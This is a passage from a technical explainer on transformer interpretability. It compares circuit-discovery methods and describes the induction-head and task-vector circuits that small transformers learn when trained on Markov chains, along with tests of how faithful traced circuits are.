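| EAP-IG | nothing (estimates the effect) | not applicable | a few times the cost of EAP |
| Trained masks | many edges together, to varying degrees | depends on the method | a training run |

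In a comparison in *Query Circuits* (2025), ACDC took about five hours on an NVIDIA A100 processor to find the circuit for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large, while EAP and EAP-IG each took less than ten seconds. Gibson and colleagues had only 23 edges to test, so they could measure each edge's importance directly and avoid the error from linear approximation.

### How accurate the methods are

EAP's estimates match measured effects poorly. When tested on completing Python documentation, they accounted for only about 27% of the variance in activation patching results. Yet EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC did. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* says this is because selecting a circuit requires getting the ranking of edges right, not the size of each effect.

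Mueller and colleagues tested the methods more broadly, on four tasks and language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They defined a circuit's faithfulness as

(circuit's score − score with everything cut) / (full model's score − score with everything cut)

so that 1 means the circuit performs the task exactly as well as the full model. They calculated this for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, then measured how far the resulting curve lies from 1 on average. A distance of 0 is best. They also trained a small model to carry out a known circuit for IOI. For this model they could calculate the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance.

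| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | IOI in GPT-2 Small (distance, lower is better) | IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B (distance, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Trained mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

EAP-IG did best on average over all tasks and models. Exact patching, which the other methods are meant to approximate, was best on GPT-2 but much worse on Qwen, and its ranking of the known circuit was worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it takes more compute, which may partly explain the poor results. They also point out that it tests each edge separately, so it may not predict the effect of cutting many at once. But the trained mask considers many edges together, and it wasn't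 the best method overall either.

Replacing vectors with values from a second input gave better circuits than replacing them with averages. For EAP on GPT-2 Small, the distance was 0.03 with a second input and 0.29 with averages. The comparison somewhat favours the second input, because Mueller and colleagues evaluated all circuits by replacing vectors with values from a second input.

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 also contains redundancy. Its primary attention heads copy the correct name to the output, and backup heads take over if researchers disable the primary ones. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that ordinary patching gives the backup heads a larger effect (0.74) than the primary heads (0.14). They then patched sets of heads while holding some later heads at their original values, so that those later heads could not compensate. This gave the primary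 heads the larger effect (1.16, compared with 0.60 for the backups).

Their search method, JuntaLearner, builds on this by learning which sets of heads have a large joint effect. It starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them. On five tasks in three language models, removing the circuits it found damaged the target task more, relative to other tasks, than removing the circuits found by EAP or EAP-IG. This is a different test from step 7, which removes everything outside the circuit. A circuit can pass step 7 even if the intact network has a backup and could do without the circuit.

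Better search helps only if better circuits get better scores. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to test whether the one with the better KL divergence also better reproduced the intact model's behaviour on new prompts. For most tasks, this meant giving the same answers as the intact model. For circuits from EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask-based method, the worse circuit scored better in 13% to 24% of pairs. They attribute many of these errors to the replaced vectors, which put the remaining components in conditions that do not occur in the intact model. When they restored some of the original vectors in 100 persistent cases, the ranking became correct in 96.

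The choice of replacement values made a large difference. Geng and colleagues created circuits by editing known ones in four language-model tasks. The error rate for these circuits was 4% to 8% with values from other prompts, 6% to 25% with averages and 19% to 53% with zeros. According to *CircuitKIT*, the choice can also change which discovery method ranks first.

These error rates do not apply directly to the Markov networks. Geng and colleagues judged behaviour mostly by the model's answers and always used values from other prompts to do it, which favours replacement with such values. A Markov network outputs a probability distribution, and two of the four algorithms can agree on the most likely next state while giving it different probabilities. KL divergence measures this difference, which a comparison of answers would miss. But step 7 replaces many vectors with averages at once, so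 the blocks left in a traced circuit also work under conditions that the intact network does not produce.

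## Circuits that count single states and pairs

The circuits for 1-Gen, 1-Mem and 2-Gen all predict from an average that an attention block computes. In 1-Gen and 1-Mem, this average covers every state in the context. In 2-Gen, it covers only the states that immediately followed earlier occurrences of the current state, and computing it takes two attention blocks.

### Averaging the whole context

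The 1-Gen circuit uses only the first layer. Att1 gives almost the same weight to every position, so its output is close to a plain average of the value vectors. After the context AABAABA, that average is

Att1 = 5/7 · v(A) + 2/7 · v(B)

This vector encodes how often each state occurred. MLP1 computes the prediction from it, and the readout converts the prediction into scores for the ten states. When Gibson and colleagues cut the connections that carry the current state's embedding, the predictions hardly changed, so the last A matters only as one of the seven states in the average.

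The circuit needs an MLP because the softmax exponentiates its inputs. To give B a probability of 2/7, the network has to produce a score of ln(2/7), plus any constant shared by all the states. A linear operation on the average cannot compute a logarithm.

An exactly uniform average contains the proportions of the states but not the length of the context. Repeating the context AABAABA once leaves the average unchanged but lowers 1-Gen's probability of B from 0.333 to 0.313, because the constants in its formula have less effect in a longer context. With uniform attention, the circuit can therefore only approximate 1-Gen, though the error shrinks as the context grows.

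The 1-Mem circuit starts with the same average but uses it to identify the training chain. According to the 1-Mem formula, the logarithm of chain k's weight is

ln w(k) = n · [f(A)·ln π_k(A) + f(B)·ln π_k(B) + …] + constant

where f(A) is the share of As in the context, π_k is chain k's stationary distribution, and the constant is the same for every chain. The bracket is a weighted sum of the shares, so Att1's average contains everything the formula needs from the context except its length, n. Suppose that one stored chain spends two thirds of its time in A and another spends one third. After five As and two Bs, the first chain is 2⁵/2² = 8 times as likely as the second.

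MLP1 receives the average and the current state's embedding, and MLP2 processes MLP1's output. Together, they must store the transition probabilities and retrieve the right ones. The network that Gibson and colleagues traced was trained on 32 chains, which have 2,880 free probabilities in total. The tracing does not show how the two MLPs divide this work. One MLP may be enough, since a one-layer network also went through a 1-Mem phase. The role of the added edge from Att2(MLP1) to the readout is also unclear.

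### The statistical induction head

For 2-Gen, the network must first add information about the previous state to each position, then use it to find the states that followed the current one.

The circuit that does this is the statistical induction head. Gibson and colleagues describe its textbook version using three subspaces of the residual stream. These are separate sets of directions, so a block can write to one without disturbing the others. Each needs at most ten of the 64 dimensions. The computation has five steps:

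1. The embedding writes each position's own state into the first subspace.
2. Att1 attends to the previous position and copies the state it finds there into the second subspace.
3. Att2 builds its query from the current state in the first subspace and its keys from the copied states in the second. It therefore attends to positions whose copied state matches the current state.
4. Att2 averages those positions' own states and writes the result into the third subspace.
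5. MLP2 turns this average into the logarithms of the predicted probabilities.

Take a chain with three states and the context BACABABA. The current state is the A at position 8.

| Position | Own state (after the embedding) | Copied state (after Att1) | Weight from position 8 in Att2 | State that Att2 reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | 0 | – |
| 2 | A | B | 0 | – |
| 3 | C | A | 1/3 | C |
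| 4 | A | C | 0 | – |
| 5 | B | A | 1/3 | B |
| 6 | A | B | 0 | – |
| 7 | B | A | 1/3 | B |
| 8 | A | B | 0 | – |

After Att2, the third subspace at position 8 holds two thirds B and one third C, the frequencies with which B and C followed A.

Nothing comes before position 1, so Att1 can only attend to position 1 itself and copies B, as if B had followed another B. If the current state were B, this would count as a false match. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand-built version of the circuit that prevents this by giving the first position a very low score in the second layer. In a long context, a single false match makes little difference anyway.

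### How sharp the attention has to be

The table assumes that both attention blocks put all their weight on the right positions, but a softmax never gives any position a weight of exactly zero. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects recipes for building algorithms into a transformer's weights. Its recipe for averaging the whole context works with an ordinary softmax, but its recipe for copying the previous position requires an idealised form of attention that gives weight only to the highest-scoring position.

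A trained network can come close to this ideal. If the previous position's score is higher than all the others by δ, and the others are equal, its weight at position i is

e^δ / (e^δ + i − 1)

At position 256, a weight of 0.9 requires a δ of about 7.7.

Let β be the corresponding advantage of matching positions in the second layer. In the example, three positions match and five do not, so each match has a weight of e^β / (3e^β + 5). If Att1 copies perfectly, Att2's average contains the following shares:

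| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| β = 2 | 0.147 | 0.581 | 0.272 |
| β = 4 | 0.024 | 0.653 | 0.323 |
| β very large | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 2-Gen's prediction | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

At β = 0, Att2 averages the whole context, and the circuit has only the information that 1-Gen uses. With a very large β, the circuit gives the exact frequencies after A, which would rule out a second A in a row. 2-Gen still gives a second A some probability because its formula adds one observation of each state. A moderate β has a similar effect because Att2 still puts some weight on positions that do not match.

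D'Angelo and colleagues extended this analysis to chains whose next state depends on the last k states. In their construction, the weight on an earlier position grows exponentially with how many of the k states before it match the last k states. Partial matches therefore also contribute, which helps when exact matches are rare.

They also showed that a start token, a fixed symbol placed before the sequence, can supply 2-Gen's extra observations. In the three-state example, suppose β is very large and the start token gets as much weight as three matching positions. If its value is an equal mixture of the three states, it adds one observation of each, which gives 2-Gen's prediction. The transformers they trained used the start token this way when they had one and relied on partial matching when they did not. Gibson and colleagues' embedding has entries only for the ten states, so their networks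 had no start token.

### The route through MLP1

In the textbook circuit, Att2 reads the embedding and Att1's output directly. Gibson and colleagues expected to find these connections in their network, but the circuit they traced runs through MLP1 instead.

| What the circuit needs | Textbook connection | Traced connection |
|---|---|---|
| Current state, for the query | embedding → Att2 queries | MLP1 → Att2 queries |
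| Previous state at each position, for the keys | Att1 → Att2 keys | MLP1 → Att2 keys |
| Own state at each position, for the average | Att2(embedding) → MLP2 | Att2(MLP1) → MLP2 |

MLP1 receives both the embedding and Att1's output, so its output at each position can encode the pair of neighbouring states. Att2 can then extract the current state for its query, the previous state for its keys, and each position's own state for the average. The attention weights still show the pattern of an induction head, but most of the information reaches Att2 through MLP1.

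The induction head does not require MLP1. Gibson and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer without it, and an induction head still developed. They suggest that MLP1 may remove noise from the pair of states or convert it into a more useful form. The tracing identifies the connections that matter in one trained network, but it does not show why training favoured them over direct connections that bypass MLP1.

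Experiments on language models also suggest that MLPs matter, though the evidence is less specific. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested how well eight small open models copied from the context after removing either each model's strongest induction head or the MLP block in the same layer. Removing the MLP had a similar or larger effect. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. This shows that copying depends on MLPs as well as attention. But an MLP cannot supply the queries, keys or values of a head in its own layer, so the result does not show that these models prepare the inputs to their induction heads as MLP1 does.

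### From copying to counting

The first known induction heads copied tokens instead of estimating probabilities. Elhage and colleagues found that the heads could continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. If the current token had not occurred before, the heads attended to the start token and had little effect. The model was small and had no MLPs, but a later correction showed that two of its induction heads were more complicated than the minimal circuit. They also used a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, not just the previous one.

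Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models. Because they could not yet work out the circuits in models with MLPs, they defined an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and make the model more likely to predict that token next (copying).

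To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the improvement between these positions was less than 0.15 early in training, then rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Induction heads appeared during the same period. When the researchers changed the architecture to make these heads easier to form, in-context learning also developed earlier.

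The timing alone does not show that the heads caused the improvement, because other multi-layer circuits might have formed at the same time. Removing heads from trained models is a more direct test. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues considered their results only suggestive of the same conclusion, and they did not remove heads from their largest models.

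Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads in a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters could do more than copy. One head matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. When predicting the number, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. The researchers suggested that such heads use the same matching operation as heads that copy, but apply it to representations more abstract than individual tokens.

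GPT-2 contains a pair of heads that fits the textbook description. According to *Talking Heads* (2024), head 4.11 (the numbers give the layer and the head) attends to the previous token and feeds the keys of induction head 5.5. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a second method in GPT-2. An earlier head finds previous occurrences of the current token and copies their positions, and the induction head then attends one position further on. This method requires the residual stream to carry information about position. Gibson and colleagues' networks encode position only by rotating queries and keys, so they cannot use the second method.

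In a Markov chain, the same state can have several different successors, so copying one earlier continuation is not enough to predict the next state. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) introduced a statistical version of the induction head, which averages over all the matches. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on chains with two or three states, and drew a new chain for each sequence so that the models could not memorise a fixed set. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous state, and the second attended to the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

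Edelman and colleagues also chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it counts pairs. Their construction divides each vector into three blocks, one for the position's own state, one for the previous state and one for the output. The blocks correspond to the three subspaces in Gibson and colleagues' description. Since the model has no MLP to compute logarithms, its scores can only be a linear function of the frequencies, but this approximation can still come close to the lowest possible loss.

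When the next state depended on the two previous states, Edelman and colleagues' networks came close to the best possible loss with three heads per layer, but with a single head they did no better than by counting pairs. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for any number of previous states if the network also has MLPs and layer normalisation. A simpler version of the construction uses two heads in the first layer. Each head combines several consecutive states into one vector, using powers of 3 as weights to preserve their order. The MLP and layer normalisation scale these vectors to the same length, so the dot product between a query and a key is highest only when all the states match. The proof does not show that training would find suitable weights.

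### What induction heads explain in language models

More recent experiments confirm that some language models depend on induction heads to continue patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test on sequences of artificial tokens. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters still did better than chance, but its performance fell sharply. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference.

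The same kind of head matters for speech. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tests SpiritLM, a model that processes both speech and text. Of the 50 heads with the strongest prefix matching on speech, 25 were also among the top 50 for text. Removing the 25 specific to speech reduced in-context learning about as much as removing all 50. Removing the 25 specific to text had a smaller effect.

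Induction heads matter less when a model has to work out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Doing this also depends on function-vector heads, whose outputs represent that task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that the two types of head are distinct but correlated mechanisms.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares removing induction heads with removing function-vector heads in a standard model, one that gained layers during training and one that reuses its layers. In all three, removing function-vector heads did more damage to learning from examples. Removing induction heads did more damage on the measure based on loss at early and late tokens, and this effect grew with context length. Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis is therefore better supported for the in-context learning they measured than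 for learning a task from examples.

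## The circuit that recognises a stored chain

The remaining circuit, for 2-Mem, identifies the training chain from pairs of neighbouring states and then looks up that chain's transition probabilities. Gibson and colleagues call it a task recognition head, where a task means predicting sequences from a particular chain.

### Encode, average, decode

The circuit works in four steps:

1. Att1 attends to the previous position, so each position now holds its own state and the one before it.
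2. MLP1 turns this pair of states into a code, a vector that can be different for every possible pair.
3. Att2 gives almost the same weight to every position, so its output is the average of the codes. This average is the task vector.
4. MLP2 combines the task vector with the current state, and the readout converts the result into scores for the next state.

Let λ be the code that Att1 and MLP1 produce together, φ(n) the task vector at position n, and ψ the function that MLP2 and the readout compute. The circuit is then

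φ(n) = (1/n) · [λ(s(0), s(1)) + λ(s(1), s(2)) + … + λ(s(n−1), s(n))]

probabilities for s(n+1) = ψ(s(n), φ(n))

At position 1, Att1 reads that position's own state, so s(0) stands for s(1).

Steps 1 and 2 also occur in the 2-Gen circuit, but there Att2 uses the current state to choose which positions to average. The average already depends on the current state, so the traced 2-Gen circuit works without the edge from MLP1 to MLP2. In 2-Mem, Att2 averages over the whole context whatever the current state is, so MLP2 has to get the current state from somewhere else. In the traced circuit, it comes from MLP1.

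MLP1's output changes completely from one position to the next, because it depends only on the latest pair. The task vector changes slowly, because each new pair is a small part of the average, only 1/200 at position 200. In a long context, the task vector settles near a value that depends on the chain and hardly at all on the particular sequence, so MLP2 can use it to recognise the chain.

Park and colleagues had already seen signs of such a circuit in the attention weights. Besides the even attention in the second layer, they found that when a network moved from 2-Gen to 2-Mem, the first layer began to attend to the current state as well as the previous one. They suggested that the first layer passes on transitions and the second layer counts them, but did not test this by intervening in the network.

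When Park and colleagues had each token encode the latest transition as well as the state, the network no longer had to construct the pairs, and the 1-Mem phase disappeared. They suspect that 2-Mem normally takes longer to learn than 1-Mem partly because it needs an attention head that combines neighbouring states.

### Why an average is enough

An average over the context loses the order of the pairs, but 2-Mem does not need their order. Its weight for chain k is a product of transition probabilities, so the logarithm of the weight is a sum with one term for each pair. Grouping identical pairs gives, for a long context,

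ln w(k) ≈ n · [f(AA)·ln T_k(A→A) + f(AB)·ln T_k(A→B) + …] + constant

where f(AB) is the share of pairs in the context that consist of an A followed by a B. This is the counterpart of the formula for 1-Mem, with pairs in place of single states.

MLP1 could encode each pair as a list containing, for each stored chain, the logarithm of the probability that the chain gives to the pair. The average of these lists would contain the bracket in the formula for every chain. MLP2 would then only have to find the chains with the highest entries and look up their predictions. With 32 chains, the list would take up half of the residual stream's 64 dimensions. With more than 64 chains, it would not fit, so the network would need a more compact code. The experiments do not show which code MLP1 learns.

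### Why MLP1 has to be nonlinear

Att1 can only add a copy of the previous state to what is already in the residual stream. Without MLP1, Att2 would therefore have to average vectors of the form a(previous state) + b(current state), which would lose the information that 2-Mem needs.

Two chains each have the states A and B. The staying chain stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and the switching chain moves to the other state with probability 0.9. Both spend half their time in each state, so how often each state occurs does not distinguish them. The table compares a sum of separate codes for two consecutive states with a feature that is 1 if those states are the same and 0 if they differ.

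| Pair | Share in the staying chain | Share in the switching chain | Sum of separate codes | "Same" feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.45 | 0.05 | a(A) + b(A) | 1 |
| AB | 0.05 | 0.45 | a(A) + b(B) | 0 |
| BA | 0.05 | 0.45 | a(B) + b(A) | 0 |
| BB | 0.45 | 0.05 | a(B) + b(B) | 1 |

The vector a(A) appears in the rows for AA and AB. Their shares add up to 0.5 in both chains, and the same is true of the other three vectors. The sums therefore average to

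½·a(A) + ½·a(B) + ½·b(A) + ½·b(B)

for both chains, whatever vectors the network uses for a and b. The "same" feature averages to 0.9 for the staying chain and 0.1 for the switching chain.

In general, the average of these sums depends only on how often each single state occurs, so a network limited to such sums would have only the evidence that 1-Mem uses.

An MLP can compute the "same" feature with two neurons from the previous state x and the current state y, where 1 represents A and −1 represents B. One neuron outputs x + y if this is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same with −x − y. Their outputs add up to 2 if the states are the same and 0 if they differ. The networks in these experiments use GELU, a smooth version of this function, which gives sums of about 1.91 and 0.

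The argument has a small gap, because it depends on every step before the average being linear, and layer normalisation is not. The number it divides by can depend on the combination of states, so a network without MLP1 might still keep some information about pairs. In the circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced, however, the codes come from MLP1. An induction head can form without MLP1, because Att2 can match and copy states that the residual stream stores separately.

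MLP2 also has to respond to the combination of the task vector and the current state. If the "same" feature is near 0.9, the most likely next state is A after an A and B after a B. If it is near 0.1, both predictions are reversed. MLP2 could not produce this pattern by adding one response to the task vector and a separate response to the current state.

As in the 1-Gen circuit, a uniform average leaves out the length of the context, which matters while the evidence is still weak. In the context AABBBA, three of the five pairs have equal states, so the feature averages 0.6 (excluding position 1, which has no previous state). The staying chain is then nine times as likely as the switching chain, and 2-Mem gives another A a probability of 0.82. With the same average over 50 pairs, the odds in favour of the staying chain would be more than three billion to one, and the probability of another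 A would be 0.9.

### What the task vector contains

To find out what the task vector represents, Gibson and colleagues recorded the output of Att2 at the end of many sequences. They plotted these vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar vectors close together. Early in training, the vectors from different chains formed diffuse, overlapping clouds. Later, each chain had its own cluster, and the clusters were still visible with 128 chains. The clusters show that the task vector contains information about the chain, but not that the network uses it.

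They used patching for that. They ran the network on one sequence (the donor) and stored Att2's output at every position. They then ran it on a sequence from another chain (the recipient) and replaced Att2's output with the stored vectors. Everything else in the second run still came from the recipient, including the current state.

If the network got information about the chain from somewhere other than Att2, its predictions should still partly follow the recipient's chain. If Att2's output contained a finished prediction, the network should predict what comes next in the donor. If the output contained only information about the chain, the network should use the donor's chain to predict what follows the recipient's current state.

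Gibson and colleagues represented the last possibility with a version of 2-Mem that weights the chains by the donor's context and takes the current state from the recipient. The patched network's predictions were close to this predictor's. In the two-state example, a network that has read a long sequence from the staying chain, ending in A, would normally assign a probability of 0.9 to another A. With a task vector from the switching chain, it would assign that probability to B instead.

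The experiment worked in networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, even though the traced circuit reproduces those networks' predictions less well. It also worked in a 1-Mem network when Gibson and colleagues replaced the output of Att1, which averages single states. Both memorising algorithms therefore use a task vector, but they build it from different statistics and in different layers.

How much information the vector contains is a separate question. Mutual information measures how many bits of uncertainty about the chain disappear once the task vector is known. If all K chains are equally likely, the maximum is log₂ K, which is 5 bits for 32 chains. Gibson and colleagues estimated this quantity in three steps:

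1. They gave the network all 100 possible sequences of two states and recorded MLP1's code for each pair.
2. From each chain's pair probabilities, they calculated the mean of the average code and how much it would vary between sequences of 128 pairs.
3. They treated this variation as Gaussian and calculated how well the resulting vectors identify the chain.

In the two-chain example, the "same" feature would have a mean of 0.9 or 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. The two distributions would hardly overlap, so the feature would provide nearly the full 1 bit. In the trained networks, the estimate rose towards log₂ K during training.

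The estimate treats the pairs in a sequence as independent draws, although neighbouring pairs share a state. Gibson and colleagues also left the network with 64 chains out of their plot because its estimate fell late in training. They think the fall was probably an artefact of how they estimated the codes.

### Chain identity or pair counts

A vector that identifies the chain might just be a record of the pairs in the context. The task vector is an average of pair codes, so it is always a compressed form of the pair frequencies. Ten states give 100 frequencies, but the vector has only 64 dimensions, so some information is lost. The network could keep the information that best reconstructs the frequencies, or the information that best separates the K stored chains.

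Gibson and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with linear decoders, which estimate a quantity from a vector using only weighted sums of its entries. They trained one decoder to identify the chain from the task vector and another to reconstruct the sequence's transition statistics. The second decoder worked on sequences from new chains, so its success could not depend on identifying a training chain and looking up its probabilities.

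The two goals overlap, since a vector that is good for one will also help with the other. For comparison, they therefore trained simple models that also average pair codes, but optimised the codes for only one of the goals. Each goal then has the score

(L − L_own) / (L_other − L_own)

where L is the decoder's loss on the transformer's task vector, L_own is the loss on a vector optimised for this goal, and L_other is the loss on a vector optimised for the other goal. A score of 0 means that the transformer's vector is as good as one built for the purpose. A score of 1 means that it is no better than a vector built for something else.

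The score for the transition statistics was above 1 at every network width and every K that Gibson and colleagues tested. The score for chain identity was below 1 as long as K was small enough for the network's width. They conclude that the task vector represents how likely each stored chain is, not the pair counts themselves.

The vector passed neither test at larger K, so the conclusion does not extend to those networks. A linear decoder can also miss information that MLP2, which is nonlinear, could extract. But the patching experiment does not depend on how MLP2 reads the vector, and it supports the same view of the vector's role.

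Small transformers also form task vectors on other problems. The name "task vector" comes from earlier work on large language models. In linear regression, the network is given a sequence of examples of an unknown linear function and must predict the function's value for a new input. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a three-layer transformer trained on this problem had a mean squared error of about 0.25 when it predicted from a task vector, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a small transformer trained on several families of sparse regression problems. The network learned to represent the families by clearly separate groups of vectors at the same time as it learned to use these vectors for its predictions. The Markov experiments add an account of which blocks write the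 vector and which block reads it.

### How many chains the network can store

An ideal 2-Mem predictor beats 2-Gen on the training chains at any K, so a network with unlimited storage would always end up with 2-Mem if it trained long enough, and there would be no threshold K2*. Some networks seem to stay with 2-Gen, which suggests a limit on what they can store or retrieve.

Gibson and colleagues estimated K2* in two ways. The figure of about 7,000 comes from the time between the sudden appearance of 2-Gen and the point at which the training loss fell below 2-Gen's. They took the median over four networks at each K and found that, apart from an offset, the time grows roughly as

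1 / (K2* − K)²

According to this formula, increasing the number of chains from 1,000 to 4,000 halves the distance to the threshold, which makes the wait four times as long.

The second estimate uses the share of chains that a network has memorised. For each training chain, Gibson and colleagues subtracted 2-Gen's loss from the network's loss on sequences from that chain. If the result was below −0.001, they counted the chain as memorised. To choose this margin, they trained three networks on an endless supply of new chains, which left nothing to memorise. These networks' scores still varied by about 0.001 from chain to chain.

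During training, the share of memorised chains rose along an S-shaped curve. Gibson and colleagues fitted such a curve at each K to estimate where the share would level off. Above about 256 chains, networks could memorise only some of their training chains, and the final share fell along a roughly straight line as K increased. Extending this line gives a share of zero at about 5,000 chains.

The two estimates are reasonably close, given how much both depend on extrapolation. The first assumes that the same formula holds up to the threshold. The second extrapolates twice, to the end of training and then to larger K, and makes the important assumption that the share of chains memorised falls in a straight line. A memory with a fixed capacity of 256 chains would hold half of 512 chains and a quarter of 1,024, so the share would never reach zero. If the share does fall in a straight line to zero,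 then beyond some point adding chains reduces the number that the network memorises as well as the share.

The network has about 91,000 weights, and 1,024 chains already have 92,160 free probabilities. With 7,000 chains there would be 630,000, or about seven for every weight. The network cannot store all of these precisely, but an imprecise memory of the right chain can still do better than 2-Gen. Even at the end of a 256-state sequence, each state has appeared only about 25 times on average, and 2-Gen has to estimate ten probabilities from those appearances.

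### A model without attention

To find out which part of the circuit sets the limit, Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model that keeps only the operations 2-Mem needs. It has no attention blocks. MLP1 receives each pair of neighbouring states directly, the model averages MLP1's outputs with equal weights, and MLP2 receives this average together with the current state:

φ(n) = average of MLP1(s(i), s(i+1)) over all pairs up to position n

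scores for s(n+1) = MLP2(s(n), φ(n))

The model's designers can choose how many dimensions the task vector has, whereas in the transformer that number is tied to the width of the residual stream. The model cannot attend to particular positions, so it cannot form an induction head.

With few training chains, the reduced model behaved like a 2-Mem network, with a lower loss than 2-Gen on training chains and a higher loss on new chains. As K increased, it lost its advantage on the training chains. Gibson and colleagues treated this crossover as the counterpart of K2* and searched for it in different versions of the model.

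| Change to the reduced model | Effect on the number of chains at the crossover |
|---|---|
| More dimensions in the task vector (up to about 100) | roughly exponential growth |
| A second hidden layer in MLP1 | almost none |
| A second hidden layer in MLP2 | about ten times as many, from around 100 to between 1,000 and 10,000 |

The difference between the two MLPs makes sense because MLP1 has to produce a code for each of the 100 possible pairs, however many chains there are, while MLP2 has to retrieve ten sets of transition probabilities for every stored chain. The size of the task vector matters because chains with similar vectors are hard to tell apart, and more dimensions leave more room between the vectors.

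Evidence from inside a full transformer also suggests that MLP2 stores the chains. Park and colleagues repeated their neuron search throughout training and found that the match was clearly closer for training chains than for new ones once the network had entered the 2-Mem phase. They also confirmed that reconstructing a single set of transition probabilities requires combining more neurons when there are more chains.

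The reduced model is a better guide to what affects the limit than to its exact value. With one hidden layer in MLP2, as in the transformer, the reduced model reached its crossover at around 100 chains, far below the 5,000 to 7,000 estimated for the transformer. Part of the discrepancy may come from the measurements. Gibson and colleagues checked whether the reduced model had beaten 2-Gen within 400,000 training steps, whereas their estimates for the transformer are for unlimited training. The networks also differ in other ways, such as how the current state reaches MLP2.

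### Generalising with a task vector

The task recognition head can work without memorising any chain if the task vector has at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states. MLP1 can then give each pair its own dimension, which makes the average a complete table of pair frequencies. MLP2 can calculate 2-Gen's prediction from that table alone.

The context BACABABA from the previous section shows how. It contains seven pairs:

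| Pair | BA | AB | AC | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the average | 3/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

The current state is A, so MLP2 uses only the entries for AB and AC. Dividing each by their sum, 3/7, gives probabilities of two thirds for B and one third for C. The induction head computes the same frequencies by selecting the positions that follow an A and then averaging, whereas here the network averages first and then MLP2 selects.

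Gibson and colleagues found that the reduced model can learn to do this. With a task vector of about 100 dimensions or more, its losses on training chains and on new chains both approached 2-Gen's as the number of training chains grew. With a much smaller vector, the average held too little information to predict accurately after every possible current state. A network too narrow for the full table can therefore do well with this circuit only by specialising in its training chains.

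The table of pairs needs far more dimensions than an induction head. For ten states, the textbook induction head needs at most 30 dimensions (three for each state), while the table needs 100. For 1,000 states, the figures would be 3,000 and one million. To generalise using the table, the model also needs an MLP2 that can pick out the right entries and normalise them, whereas attention does most of this work in an induction head.

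A full transformer can also generalise this way. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers in which Att2 had to give every position the same weight, which rules out an induction head. Once the residual stream was wider than about 100 dimensions, all four phases appeared, including 2-Gen.

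## How far a traced circuit can be trusted

A transformer can reach 2-Gen with or without an induction head, so two networks can make the same predictions with different circuits. Tracing is meant to show which circuit a network uses, but a traced circuit can also be misleading. It may not reproduce the network's predictions on its own, or it may depend on what the researchers substitute for the missing information. It may also be only one of several circuits that work equally well.

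### Whether the circuit works alone

Researchers can test a circuit by replacing vectors inside or outside it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) distinguish four versions of the test. Each uses an original input and an altered one with a different right answer.

| Input to the model | Replacement | Expected result if the circuit is right | Property tested |
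|---|---|---|---|
| original | values from the altered input, outside the circuit | the model still gives the original answer | sufficiency |
| altered | values from the original input, inside the circuit | the model switches to the original answer | sufficiency |
| original | values from the altered input, inside the circuit | the model no longer gives the original answer | necessity |
| altered | values from the original input, outside the circuit | the model still doesn't give the original answer | necessity |

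Gibson and colleagues tested sufficiency by cutting every edge outside a circuit at once. They also added and removed single edges and corrected the circuits accordingly, after which they considered all four circuits both sufficient and necessary.

The test shows that each edge is necessary only in the sense that the circuit needs it when all the edges outside the circuit are cut. The intact network might still work without the circuit if those other edges can take over, as the backup heads do in GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Cutting edges one at a time in the intact network provides some evidence against this, since every edge in the final circuits passed the importance threshold except the one from Att2(MLP1) to the readout in the 2-Gen and 1-Mem circuits.

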